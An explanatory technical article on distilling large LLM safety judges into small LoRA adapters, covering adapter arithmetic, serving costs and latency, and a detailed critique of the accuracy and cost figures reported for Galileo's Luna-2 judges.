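# Distilling LLM judges into small LoRA adapters for low-cost safety checks

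## What a judge, a distilled judge and a low-rank adapter are

Companies that offer public chatbots often pay for a second language model, called a judge, to check what the chatbot reads and writes. A large model can do this from written instructions alone, but it is slow and every message adds to the cost. A distilled judge is a small model trained to copy the safety verdicts of a much larger one, and it costs less to run. A training method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets many small judges share most of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

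### The judge, and why operators sample

*Eval-driven development*, an engineering guide from Airbnb by Girme, Miller and colleagues, works through a fictionalized case of a chatbot that answers customers' questions about a travel company's support policies. The team runs 100 questions through a prototype and reads every answer. Fifteen answers contain policy details that appear nowhere in the source documents, eight are too wordy, five refuse a valid question and three have broken formatting. Ordinary code can catch the broken formatting, but the other faults need something that understands the text. So do the safety checks that an operator would probably add, which are questions such as whether the customer's message is a prompt injection (text written to override the chatbot's instructions) or whether the reply gives away somebody's personal data.

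A judge is a language model that performs a check. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being evaluated, C is the context (usually a prompt template, sometimes with the earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, and P is the model that generates the evaluation E. The evaluation can be a score from 1 to 10 or a preference between two answers, but for safety checks it is mostly a yes or no.

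A frontier judge is a large, expensive model that follows a prompt describing the check, without being trained for it. In Girme and colleagues' sample prompt for a readability check, the judge must return a reason first and then a score of 1 or 0. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it, so a reason written first can influence the score. The operator also has to pay for a paragraph of text to get a one-bit score. The guide recommends a separate judge for each dimension, so running five checks on each of 100,000 replies a day takes 500,000 calls.

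Operators often avoid this by judging only a sample. The Airbnb walkthrough ends with judges running on 5% of live traffic each day. Jujara's *Building a Rigorous Conversation Quality Evaluation System for Superhuman Go* describes a judge that runs once a day on about 500 conversations with an AI assistant. Vendors of monitoring software also recommend sampling. Splunk's *configure evaluators* suggests evaluating everything during development and a small sample in production, and Fiddler's *configure evaluator downsampling* says a 5–20% sample works as well as full coverage for watching trends.

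Sampling is good enough for tracking trends. If 3% of replies are rude, a few thousand judged replies will show it. But sampling can miss rare, serious failures. Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 replies leak personal data. A 5% sample will contain one of them on average, and none on roughly 36 days in 100. A daily job also runs too late to block a reply before the customer reads it. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of distilled judges from the company Galileo, gives the cost of judging all traffic as the reason teams sample and accept the blind spots.

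### Distillation

Distillation is training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. For a safety check, the operator collects messages, has the frontier judge give a verdict on each, and trains the small model to give the same verdicts. The expensive model then runs only once, on the training set, instead of on every message the product receives.

Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* describes the same arrangement for a search engine. People label a modest number of examples, and engineers use those labels to tune a large model's prompt. Once the large model is good enough, it produces hundreds of thousands or millions of labels to train the smaller model that handles live searches. Dropbox could not use the large model for live searches because it was too slow and could not take in enough text at once.

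The student can learn from the judge's raw scores as well as its final answer. Before it picks a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores show how close the alternatives came. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, Meta used the logits of the larger 8B and 70B models as targets when pre-training the 1B and 3B models of its Llama 3.2 family (the names give the approximate number of weights, in billions). An operator who rents a frontier judge often gets only the written answer, and the student then learns from the verdicts alone.

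Either way, the teacher's mistakes go into the training data. In the Airbnb walkthrough, the first version of the judge that checks for invented policy details agrees with the product manager only 78% of the time, because it marks accurate paraphrases as unfaithful. Rewriting the prompt raises agreement to 88%. A student trained on the first version's judgments would have learned to make the same mistake.

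### What LoRA changes in the model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers (3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B) and passes that list through a stack of layers, multiplying it by several matrices in each. Ordinary fine-tuning works, but it adjusts all of these matrices, so an operator who fine-tunes a model for each of ten checks ends up with ten complete models.

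Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix W frozen and train a small correction beside it. For an input x the layer computes

h = Wx + s·BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. The factor s equals α/r, where α is a constant the engineer picks. This scaling is meant to reduce the retuning needed when the rank changes. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training changes only A and B.

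The frozen model is the backbone. The full set of A and B matrices for one check, across all the layers, is the adapter.

LoRA trains fewer weights because W holds d × k, while A and B together hold only r × (d + k). However, the correction can push the output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task needs few directions, and their results support this. On GLUE, a set of mostly classification tasks in language understanding, full fine-tuning of the 355-million-weight model RoBERTa-large scored 88.9 on average. LoRA scored 89.0 while training 0.8 million weights. The full fine-tuning score came from earlier papers, so the 0.1-point difference is not meaningful, but there is no sign of a loss. Sorting short texts into classes is also close to what a judge does. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) call LoRA the standard approach for fine-tuning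 large models in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*.

### The size of one adapter

Llama-3.2-3B is typical in size for a backbone in this work. It has 28 layers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Each layer has seven matrices that LoRA can adapt. Four are in attention, which lets one token draw on information from the others, and three are in the feed-forward block that follows. The key and value matrices are narrower than the other two attention matrices because groups of attention heads share them.

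| Matrix | Size | Adapter weights per layer at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,072 × 3,072 | 98,304 |
| Key | 1,024 × 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Value | 1,024 × 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Output | 3,072 × 3,072 | 98,304 |
| Gate | 8,192 × 3,072 | 180,224 |
| Up | 8,192 × 3,072 | 180,224 |
| Down | 3,072 × 8,192 | 180,224 |

The query row, for example, is 16 × (3,072 + 3,072). Adapting the four attention matrices adds 327,680 weights per layer, or 9,175,040 over 28 layers. That is 0.3% of the model's 3.2 billion weights and takes 18 MB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Adapting all seven matrices adds 24,313,856 weights, which is 0.75% of the model and takes 49 MB. Both totals match published adapters. Raghul09, in *llama code gen lora*, reports 9,175,040 trainable weights for a rank-16 attention adapter on this model, and Hugging Face's *clinical llm r32* lists 24,313,856 for a rank-16 run on all seven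 matrices.

The backbone takes 6.4 GB at the same precision. Storing a hundred checks as full models would therefore take about 640 GB, while one backbone with a hundred attention adapters takes a little over 8 GB.

Rank 16 is also typical in practice. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models and found a median rank of 16, with three quarters of the adapters covering all seven matrices. The files are usually larger than the calculations above suggest, because most people save them at 32 bits. The median file for 8B models was 160 MiB. The per-layer weight count for Llama 3.1 8B in *Turbo Connection* (2026) gives the same size for a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices at 32 bits.

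Quoted percentages vary more than this agreement suggests. Goel and colleagues report that their adapters are about 3% of the backbone, but their stated default, rank 16 on the attention matrices, comes to about 0.3% on a 3B Llama. Reaching 3% would take roughly rank 64 on all seven matrices. Memory estimates are therefore more reliable when calculated for the specific model and settings.

### Merged and unmerged adapters

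Once training ends, the operator can run the adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it by computing W + s·BA once, storing the result in place of W, and discarding the separate matrices. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original, but it can perform only one check. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can quickly switch tasks by subtracting one correction and adding another, but the copy in memory still contains only one adapter at a time. Running five merged judges side by side on the 3B backbone would require five copies of the model, with 32 GB of weights in total.

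With an unmerged adapter, the server keeps one unchanged W, computes Wx for every request, and adds s·BAx for whichever check the request names. This lets many checks share a backbone, and suitable software can run requests for different adapters through the model together. For the query matrix above, the adapter adds 98,304 multiplications per token to the original 9.4 million, or about 1%.

The delay can be larger than the arithmetic implies, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many tiny operations less efficiently than a few big ones. Hu and colleagues measured this on an older design that inserts small extra layers between the existing ones. The extra layers slowed GPT-2 medium by 2–3% on a batch of 32 long inputs and by 21–30% on a single short input. These figures don't carry over directly to LoRA, because its correction runs alongside W instead of after it, but they do show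 why "under 1% more weights" is a poor guide to speed.

### Prefill and the KV cache

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it can process the input tokens in parallel because the whole input is already available. In the second, it writes the output one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. A frontier judge that writes an explanation can spend much of its time in the second phase. A distilled judge that answers with a single token skips nearly all of that phase, so its running cost comes almost entirely from prefill and depends mainly on the length of the message.

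During prefill, the attention mechanism computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. It uses them again when processing later tokens, so the server stores them in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the text for each new output token. Servers also reuse the cache between requests that begin with the same text. On Llama-3.2-3B, each token needs 28 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers, or about 115 kB at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore fills 115 MB, more than six attention adapters. Kliukovkin notes that adapters and the cache compete for the same GPU memory.

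He also notes that a cache computed under one adapter is generally invalid under another, which matters a great deal for safety checks. An adapter usually changes the key and value matrices, and even one that leaves them alone changes what each layer passes to the next, so the keys and values in later layers still differ. Five adapters that check the same conversation therefore need five prefills of the same text, unless the operator takes special measures.

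### Earlier safety classifiers

The older way to get a cheap check was to train an encoder, a model such as BERT or DeBERTa that labels text but does not generate it. Galileo still built its checks this way in 2024. Goel and colleagues report that each check typically needed around 100,000 training examples and its own hosted model, which made a large set of checks very costly to build and maintain. Public moderation services such as Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint also used classifiers, with a fixed list of categories.

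Llama Guard, from 2023, replaced the classifier with a language model. Meta trained Llama 2 7B to label users' messages and chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is a guard model, meaning that its maker releases it already trained for this job. The forbidden categories are listed in the prompt, so an operator can change them without retraining the model.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, then used LoRA to adapt Llama Guard to their own list of categories. They trained two rank-16 adapters on the same 11,000 human-labelled conversations, one treating the ambiguous category "Needs Caution" as unsafe and the other treating it as safe. The stricter version raised F1 on their own test set from 0.62 to 0.85. (F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe messages that the model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are right.) On OpenAI's moderation dataset,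 which follows a different policy, the stricter version lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.68 while the lenient one held at 0.77, so part of the gain was specific to one interpretation of the rules.

*IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model for Indian languages, still uses this recipe. It is a rank-16 adapter on Google's Gemma-3, with 23 categories in a single prompt. In both projects each adapter covers a whole list of categories, whereas in Galileo's Luna-2 each adapter handles one check. Ghosh and colleagues got their labels from 12 annotators, who agreed with one another about 74% of the time. A distilled judge gets most or all of its labels from a frontier judge instead.

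## Luna-2: one system from training data to deployment

Galileo, a company that sells software for monitoring AI products, published its paper on Luna-2 in February 2026. The paper describes a set of distilled judges from their training labels to the server that runs them, so it is a useful case to compare the individual steps against. Galileo offers Luna-2 only to customers on its top subscription tier. Cisco announced in April 2026 that it intended to buy Galileo for its own Splunk business, and Narcisi (2026), in *Inside Cisco's AI Pivot*, counts Galileo among the acquisitions Cisco has made. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* now advertises judges of the same design under a new name. All the performance figures for Luna-2 come from people who sell it, and several contradict each other.

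### From a message to a score

A Luna-2 check starts from a prompt template, which is fixed text with a gap for the message. Palackel and Lacey print a template for toxicity in *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill*, a company post about training custom versions. It instructs the model to answer "true" if the text is toxic and "false" if it isn't. The frontier judge's prompt for prompt injection, which Goel and colleagues reprint, is much longer. It defines the attack, lists some of its varieties, and instructs the model to think step by step and write an explanation before the verdict. The distilled judge can work with a shorter prompt because training has already put the definition into its adapter.

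The model reads the filled-in template once. At the last position it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them. A chatbot would turn all of these into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Luna-2 needs only the logits for "true" and "false", z_true and z_false:

confidence = e^z_true / (e^z_true + e^z_false)

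Suppose z_true is 4.0 and z_false is 2.5. Then e^4.0 is 54.6 and e^2.5 is 12.2, so the confidence is 54.6 / 66.8, or 0.82. Only the gap between the two logits matters, so logits of 9.0 and 7.5 would also give 0.82.

Restricting the softmax to the two answer words can hide cases where the model gives most of its probability to another token. Suppose a third token, perhaps the start of a sentence, has a logit of 6.0. An ordinary softmax over those three tokens would give "true" a probability of only 0.12, but the restricted version still returns 0.82. Palackel and Lacey describe training the model to put almost all of its probability on the two answer words, which makes this case unlikely on familiar inputs. It's less clear whether it is also unlikely on unfamiliar ones.

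The operator flags a message when the score passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags a message whenever the "true" logit is larger than the other, and a threshold of 0.8 requires it to be larger by about 1.4. The score is repeatable because the server reads it directly instead of sampling a word, but that doesn't make it a reliable probability. In *Scaling Evaluation Infrastructure*, a chapter of Galileo's handbook, Bhavsar recommends training on roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, but warns that the resulting model will greatly overestimate the failure rate in real traffic until someone recalibrates it.

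Goel and colleagues report accuracy for five checks, and the true/false score covers three of them. The other two, tone and personal data, have several possible labels, so they need other output formats.

### The adapters and their training data

Luna-2's adapters are rank 16 on the attention matrices by default, and most of the headline results use Llama-3.2-3B as the backbone. By calculation, such an adapter is 0.3% of the backbone's size, or 18 MB, whereas the paper gives 3%, which would be about 190 MB. Bhavsar's chapter supports the calculated figure, since it gives adapter files of 10–50 MB. The 3% figure looks like a mistake or a description of some other configuration. An operator with a hundred checks would need about 2 GB of GPU memory for the adapters at 0.3%, or 19 GB at 3%.

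Several large models label part of the training data by majority vote. This removes errors that only one model makes, but models given the same badly worded definition will often misread it in the same way, and voting can't correct that. For prompt injection and context adherence (whether the source documents support an answer), Goel and colleagues trained the adapters on internal company data and tested them on public datasets. This is a better test than holding back part of the training data, because the test examples come from a different source.

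Galileo's figures for how many examples a check needs are hard to reconcile. Goel and colleagues give 2,000–5,000 in one place and 30,000–100,000 in another. According to Galileo's documentation, adapting a model to one customer's use takes about 4,000, and Bhavsar recommends 1,000–10,000. The larger range may apply to ready-made checks, which have to work for every customer, and the smaller figures to adapting a model for a single customer. At 100,000 examples, Luna-2 would need as much data as Galileo's older encoders.

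Customers can train their own check without labelling thousands of messages. Galileo's *Custom AI judges, trained where your data lives* describes expanding 300 labelled examples into a training set of 3,000 rows. In Palackel and Lacey's more detailed account, the customer labels 300–500 examples, and the software uses about fifty as seeds and keeps the rest for testing. A language model writes thousands of new examples from these seeds. The software then uses the original frontier judge's prompt to score the new examples and filter out any that don't fit the check's definition.

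This keeps the test examples out of training, but what the student learns about violations comes mostly from a model's output. Palackel and Lacey therefore advise customers to improve the judge prompt before distilling it. Fifty seeds are also few for a failure that takes varied forms. If real customers leak account numbers in ways that neither the seeds nor the generated examples cover, the training set will miss them.

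### Reported accuracy

Goel and colleagues report accuracy as F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A judge with precision 0.9 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Precision and recall both depend on which answer counts as positive. For prompt injection, the natural choice is the attack.

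The paper compares Luna-2 with GPT-4.1 and with the same 3B Llama model before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 uses ChainPoll, a method from Galileo's own researchers that runs a step-by-step judge several times on the same input and combines the verdicts. In this comparison, the judge runs three times. The untuned Llama model has to answer without reasoning first.

| Check | Luna-2 3B | GPT-4.1, polled three times | Untuned 3B Llama |
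|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Context adherence | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Tool selection quality | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Tone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Personal data (PII) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Tool selection quality measures whether a chatbot that can call outside software chose the right tool with the right arguments, or was right not to call one.

According to the abstract, Luna-2 matches the best judges built on large models. That's a fair summary of most of these rows, although GPT-4.1 is the only large model in the accuracy comparison. The exception is prompt injection, where Luna-2 has an F1 of 0.94 and GPT-4.1 has 0.97. Luna-2's shortfall from a perfect score is twice as large, and an operator who blocks attacks will notice that difference more than a small gain on tone.

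For prompt injection, the paper uses Safe-Guard, a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tool selection test uses a sample of the public Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that Goel and colleagues relabelled to fit their own definition. The context adherence test uses RAGBench, a public dataset that Galileo made. The tone set, with about 4,500 examples, and the PII set are Galileo's private data, so outsiders cannot repeat those two tests. They are also the only two on which Luna-2 beats GPT-4.1. A student model trained on a company's labels has an advantage over a prompted model when the same company labelled the test set, because it can learn conventions that are not in the prompt.

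The definitions matter even where the data is public. The judge prompt for prompt injection also covers "any malicious query with ill intent" and requests for stories that contain vulnerabilities. An operator who wants to catch only attempts to override the chatbot's instructions would need a narrower check. Palackel and Lacey say that an off-the-shelf small model will do worse than a frontier judge on a customer's own policies until someone fine-tunes it on the customer's data. The F1 table gives little information about accuracy on such policies.

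### What a constant answer scores

F1 ignores correct negative verdicts, since they enter into neither precision nor recall. This allows a judge that has learned nothing to score well. If it answers "true" every time, it finds every true case, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of test cases that really are true. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, reports this baseline alongside several trained classifiers. Malicious prompts make up 66% of the test set, so calling everything malicious scores 79.5%. Akhi's own classifier scores 77.9%, even though its accuracy is higher (75.5% against 66.0%). The classifier missed many attacks of three types that Akhi had deliberately kept out of its training data.

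The baseline is much higher on Luna-2's context-adherence test, where about 88% of the answers are adherent, meaning the documents support them. If "adherent" is the positive class, a judge that always answers "true" has precision of about 0.88, recall of 1.00 and an F1 of about 0.93. Luna-2's 0.95 is only slightly higher.

Goel and colleagues also trained this check on seven backbones to show that the method doesn't depend on one model. The last column below is not in the paper. It is an estimate of the share of unsupported answers each judge catches, assuming that 88% of answers are adherent and that adherent is the positive class.

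| Backbone | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsupported answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 47% |
| Ministral-3B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | almost none |
| Qwen-3B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Qwen-4B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | almost none |
| Ministral-8B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | almost none |
| Qwen-8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 63% |

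Three of the seven backbones have exactly the scores of a judge that always answers "true". One of them is Llama-3.1-8B, and Galileo's documentation lists an 8B Llama as one of the two sizes behind its commercial checks. Goel and colleagues conclude from the table that performance is similar across backbones. The F1 scores are similar, but that's because F1 barely separates a working judge from one that approves everything. Bhavsar's chapter warns that a model trained on imbalanced data can default to the majority class, but the scores don't show whether that happened here.

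The estimate for the default backbone starts from 1,000 answers, of which 880 are supported and 120 are not. With recall of 0.96, the judge approves 845 of the supported answers and wrongly flags 35. With precision of 0.93, those 845 are 93% of everything it approves, so it also approves about 64 unsupported answers and catches the other 56, or about 47% of the 120. Rounding in the published figures could move this rate by several percentage points, but not close to 95%.

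Always answering "true" makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 answers, Luna-2 makes about 99, and GPT-4.1 makes roughly 70, based on its F1 of 0.96. So on this check, Luna-2's error rate is closer to that of always answering "true" than to that of GPT-4.1, the judge it is supposed to match.

All of this assumes that adherent is the positive class, which is likely. The judge prompt defines "true" as an answer that the documents support. If unsupported answers were the positive class instead, recall of 1.00 would mean that three separately trained models each caught practically every unsupported answer and all had the same precision, which is very unlikely.

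*RAGBench* (2024) gives an idea of how hard that would be. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal fine-tuned a 400-million-weight encoder on the benchmark's training data and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspect than a random supported one. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5. Across the benchmark's twelve datasets, the encoder scored between 0.64 and 0.87, and GPT-3.5 as a prompted judge scored between 0.51 and 0.65. Newer and larger models should do better, but it would be remarkable if three of them all reached perfect recall.

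The same reasoning affects how to read the untuned model's F1 of 0.43. On a set where 88% of answers are adherent, tossing a coin would score about 0.64. To score 0.43, the untuned model must have approved only around 30% of the adherent answers, so it answered "false" far too often. Goel and colleagues take the low score as evidence that fine-tuning is critical. It may be, but a lower threshold might have raised the score without any training, and the F1 table doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the threshold.

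Goel and colleagues describe their test sets as human-annotated, but Friel and colleagues had GPT-4 label RAGBench. GPT-4 marked which sentences of each answer the documents supported, and an answer counted as adherent only if every sentence was supported. On the one component with human labels, questions about a Jeep manual, GPT-4 agreed with people on 93% of answers. Disagreement on 7% of answers is a lot when only about 12% are unsupported. Differences of 0.01 in F1 between judges are smaller than this uncertainty in the labels.

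The problem is less likely to affect the prompt-injection result, because giving the same answer every time would score 0.94 there only if about 89% of the test messages were attacks. The tool-selection result is more doubtful, because "true" in that check means the chatbot followed all the guidelines, which it probably did more often than not in most test sets of this kind. An operator can avoid this problem by making failure the positive class and reporting precision and recall separately. Even then, precision can be much higher on a test set than in live traffic, where failures are rarer.

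### Cost

The paper's cost comparison uses a typical safety check with 1,250 input tokens.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 evaluations | Latency | Cost relative to Luna-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna-2 3B | $0.01 | 150 ms | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.75 | 2,800 ms | 75 |
| Azure Content Safety | $1.65 | 312 ms | 165 |
| GPT-4.1 | $3.60 | 3,000 ms | 360 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low thinking | $5.85 | 6,900 ms | 585 |
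| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8.20 | 6,700 ms | 820 |

Azure Content Safety is Microsoft's moderation service, and the others are general-purpose language models.

Luna-2's reported saving is "over 80x" in the abstract but 360-fold against GPT-4.1 in the table. In the paper's text, GPT-4.1 costs $2.00 and Luna-2 costs $0.01 to $0.02, a saving of 100- to 200-fold. Galileo advertises Luna-2 on its product page as "up to 98%" cheaper than GPT-4.1, a saving of up to 50-fold. The price in Galileo's documentation is $0.02 per million tokens, or $0.025 for the same 1,000 evaluations, which would make the saving 144-fold. Part of the spread comes from rounding, since $0.01 could stand for anything from $0.005 to $0.015.

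Every version of the figure supports the claim that Luna-2 is far cheaper per call. For a budget, the difference between 50-fold and 360-fold matters less than the price of the judge Luna-2 replaces, because the small model's bill is tiny either way. An operator already using GPT-4.1 mini pays about a fifth as much as one using GPT-4.1. The accuracy comparison leaves out the mini model, so the paper doesn't show how much F1 an operator would lose by switching to it from GPT-4.1.

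The judge in the accuracy table probably costs more than $3.60. Goel and colleagues say the cost comparison uses step-by-step reasoning but don't mention the three polls. If $3.60 covers a single call, the version of GPT-4.1 that scored 0.96 costs three times as much.

Luna-2's one-token answer helps explain its lower latency, because a large model takes seconds to write an explanation, but it can't by itself explain the lower cost. Palackel and Lacey attribute both savings to the one-token answer and say the model's small size has nothing to do with them. Galileo's documentation lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens, so reading 1,250 tokens a thousand times costs $3.13. A frontier judge that answered with one token would therefore still cost over a hundred times as much as Luna-2.

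The cost of $0.01 per 1,000 evaluations also depends on keeping the server busy. At 150 ms each, 1,000 evaluations run one after another would occupy a GPU for 150 seconds. One cent for that time works out to 24 cents an hour, well below normal rental prices. Processing many requests together makes up the difference, though a GPU can complete only a limited number of checks per second. An operator with light traffic also pays for the time the GPU is idle.

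The company's larger claims are hard to reconcile with its own prices. Palackel and Lacey's example of a runaway bill assumes five cents per GPT-4.1 call, about 14 times the figure in the paper's table. At the table's rate, a call would need around 17,000 input tokens to cost that much. Goel and colleagues also say that Luna-2 processes over 100 billion tokens a month and saves customers over $30 million a year. At the table's price, sending 100 billion tokens a month through GPT-4.1 would cost about $3.5 million a year. The $30 million is possible if each token is counted once in the 100 billion but goes through around nine checks, or if customers would otherwise have used a more expensive judge. The figure is probably best read as what customers would have spent on checking everything with a large model, which most of them would never have done.

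### Latency

Goel and colleagues measured latency on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the H100 and the older A100. Galileo's documentation covers the same combinations and reports much shorter times. Each cell below gives the paper's figure first and the documentation's second, in milliseconds.

| Model and GPU | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, H100 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 15 | 600 / 141 | 6,000 / 2,800 |
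| 8B, H100 | 100 / 16 | 150 / 30 | 1,000 / 277 | 10,000 / 4,710 |
| 3B, A100 | 150 / 27 | 200 / 85 | 1,200 / 750 | 20,000 / 12,500 |
| 8B, A100 | 200 / 51 | 300 / 177 | 2,000 / 1,510 | 30,000 / 21,200 |

On short inputs, the paper's times are 85 to 150 ms longer in every row. A fixed overhead, such as passing the request between programs, would produce that pattern, and Goel and colleagues say they measured each query end to end. That overhead wouldn't explain the gaps of several seconds at 100,000 tokens, but better software or a different server load might. Galileo warns that latency varies a lot with load. Splunk promises a verdict from Eval-G1 in about a third of a second, which is slower than either set of figures for short messages, so its number is probably the safest of the three for planning.

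The claimed 20-fold speed-up compares 150 ms for Luna-2 on an A100 with 3,000 ms for GPT-4.1. The paper's text gives 150 ms for both the 3B and the 8B model, but in its measurements the 8B model takes 200–300 ms on inputs of about this length, a 10- to 15-fold speed-up. Either response time is short enough to check a message before the customer sees a reply.

Long inputs take disproportionately longer to check. Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so its work grows with the square of the input's length and starts to dominate beyond 10,000–20,000 tokens. In both sets of measurements, the 3B model takes about 17 times as long on an A100 for 100,000 tokens as for 15,000, though the input is less than seven times as long. Conversations with a support chatbot will rarely reach 100,000 tokens, but the log of an AI agent that has read several documents easily can. Checking such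 a log takes between 3 and 30 seconds, depending on the model, the GPU and which set of figures is right. Goel and colleagues suggest splitting long inputs into pieces or truncating them, which restores the speed, but the judge may then miss an attack whose parts fall in different pieces.

Galileo reports that the 3B model takes 155 ms for 2,000 tokens and 1.66 seconds for 15,000 on an L4, a smaller GPU that costs less to run. The company supports the L4 for scoring logs, but not for blocking messages in real time.

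## Working out whether a distilled judge saves money

Vendors quote savings per call. A distilled judge can be hundreds of times cheaper per call and still raise the operator's total bill, because building it costs money and a rented GPU costs the same whether it is in use or idle. Whether it saves money depends mostly on how many checks the operator runs per day and the price of the judge it would replace.

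### The two bills

Over T days, a frontier judge behind an API costs

C_frontier = p · N · T

where p is the price per check and N is the number of checks a day. The bill for a distilled judge has more parts:

C_distilled = L + S + K + E + (24 · g · h + u) · T

L is the cost of the teacher's labels. S is the cost of the gold set, the human-labeled examples kept out of training to measure the judge. K is the cost of training runs, and E is the cost of engineering. The operator rents g GPUs at h dollars an hour, and u is the daily cost of upkeep, which is mostly people's time.

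N is missing from the second formula. Until traffic outgrows the GPUs, an extra check costs nothing, and a quiet day saves nothing. Setting the two bills equal gives the break-even volume:

N* = (24 · g · h + u + (L + S + K + E) / T) / p

If the distilled judge is unsure about a share e of all cases and passes them to a frontier judge, the operator still pays p for each of those, so p in this formula becomes (1 − e) · p. An operator who would measure the frontier judge on a gold set too can leave out S, since they pay that cost either way.

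### How many checks one GPU can do

When a model reads a token, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A check of 1,250 tokens on a model with 3.2 billion weights therefore takes about 2 × 3.2 × 10^9 × 1,250 = 8 × 10^12 operations. The true figure is nearer 7 × 10^12, because about 12% of the weights are in the vocabulary table, which the judge needs in full only at the last position. Attention offsets some of this by adding about 3% at this length. The first estimate is close enough for a budget.

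NVIDIA's H100 can do just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing that by the number of operations per check gives a ceiling of about 125 checks a second, or 10.8 million a day. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the ceiling but might reduce accuracy.

No server runs at its peak all the time. Galileo's documented 85 ms for 2,000 tokens on an A100 is just under half of that GPU's peak. Its 15 ms on an H100 would be about 85% of peak, which is hard to believe at 16-bit precision. A planning figure of 40% seems reasonable, which gives 50 checks a second on an H100.

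The table shows this in dollars per thousand checks. The first price is $60 a day, or $2.50 an hour. The other two are from late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The cloud provider Nebius lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand in its *AI Cloud pricing*.

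| Checks a day on one H100 | Average per second | At $2.50 an hour | At $2.74 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800,000 (ceiling) | 125 | $0.006 | $0.006 | $0.010 |
| 4,320,000 (40% of peak) | 50 | $0.014 | $0.015 | $0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | $0.06 | $0.07 | $0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | $0.60 | $0.66 | $1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | $6.00 | $6.58 | $10.80 |

The cost per check varies a thousandfold, almost entirely because of idle GPU time. At 10,000 checks a day, the 3B model costs more per check than GPT-4.1 did in Galileo's comparison. To match Luna-2's advertised price of $0.01 per thousand checks, an H100 at Nebius's price would have to run at its theoretical peak around the clock.

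Few operators have enough traffic to keep an H100 busy with one check. Nebius rents the L40S, a smaller GPU with about a third of the H100's peak compute, from $1.55 an hour. The L40S can run at most about 45 checks a second, which is more than enough for a million checks a day. But an operator who blocks messages in real time needs capacity for the busiest minute and probably a second GPU in case the first one fails. Adding the second GPU doubles the rent.

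### The break-even

Counting only rent, a GPU at $60 a day costs the same as a frontier judge at $3.60 per thousand checks when the volume is about 16,700 checks a day (60 / 0.0036). Below that volume, the frontier judge is cheaper, and the GPU would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Updating this comparison to late 2026 requires a new price for the frontier judge. The $3.60 per thousand checks for GPT-4.1 is consistent with replies of about 140 tokens at that model's list prices of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. OpenAI's equivalent list prices for GPT-6 are $10 and $50 for the largest model, Astra; $2 and $10 for the middle one, Sol; and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smallest, Luna. With the same check and reply length, a thousand checks would cost $19.50 on Astra, $3.90 on Sol and just under $0.20 on Luna. If Sol writes 1,000 more tokens of reasoning before each answer,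 its cost rises to $13.90.

The one-off costs need assumptions about labour, so the following are only illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 messages, three Astra verdicts on each | $293 |
| Gold set | 500 messages, two people, two minutes each, $40 an hour | $1,333 |
| Training | 20 runs of ten minutes on an H100 | $9 |
| Engineering | 80 hours at $100 | $8,000 |
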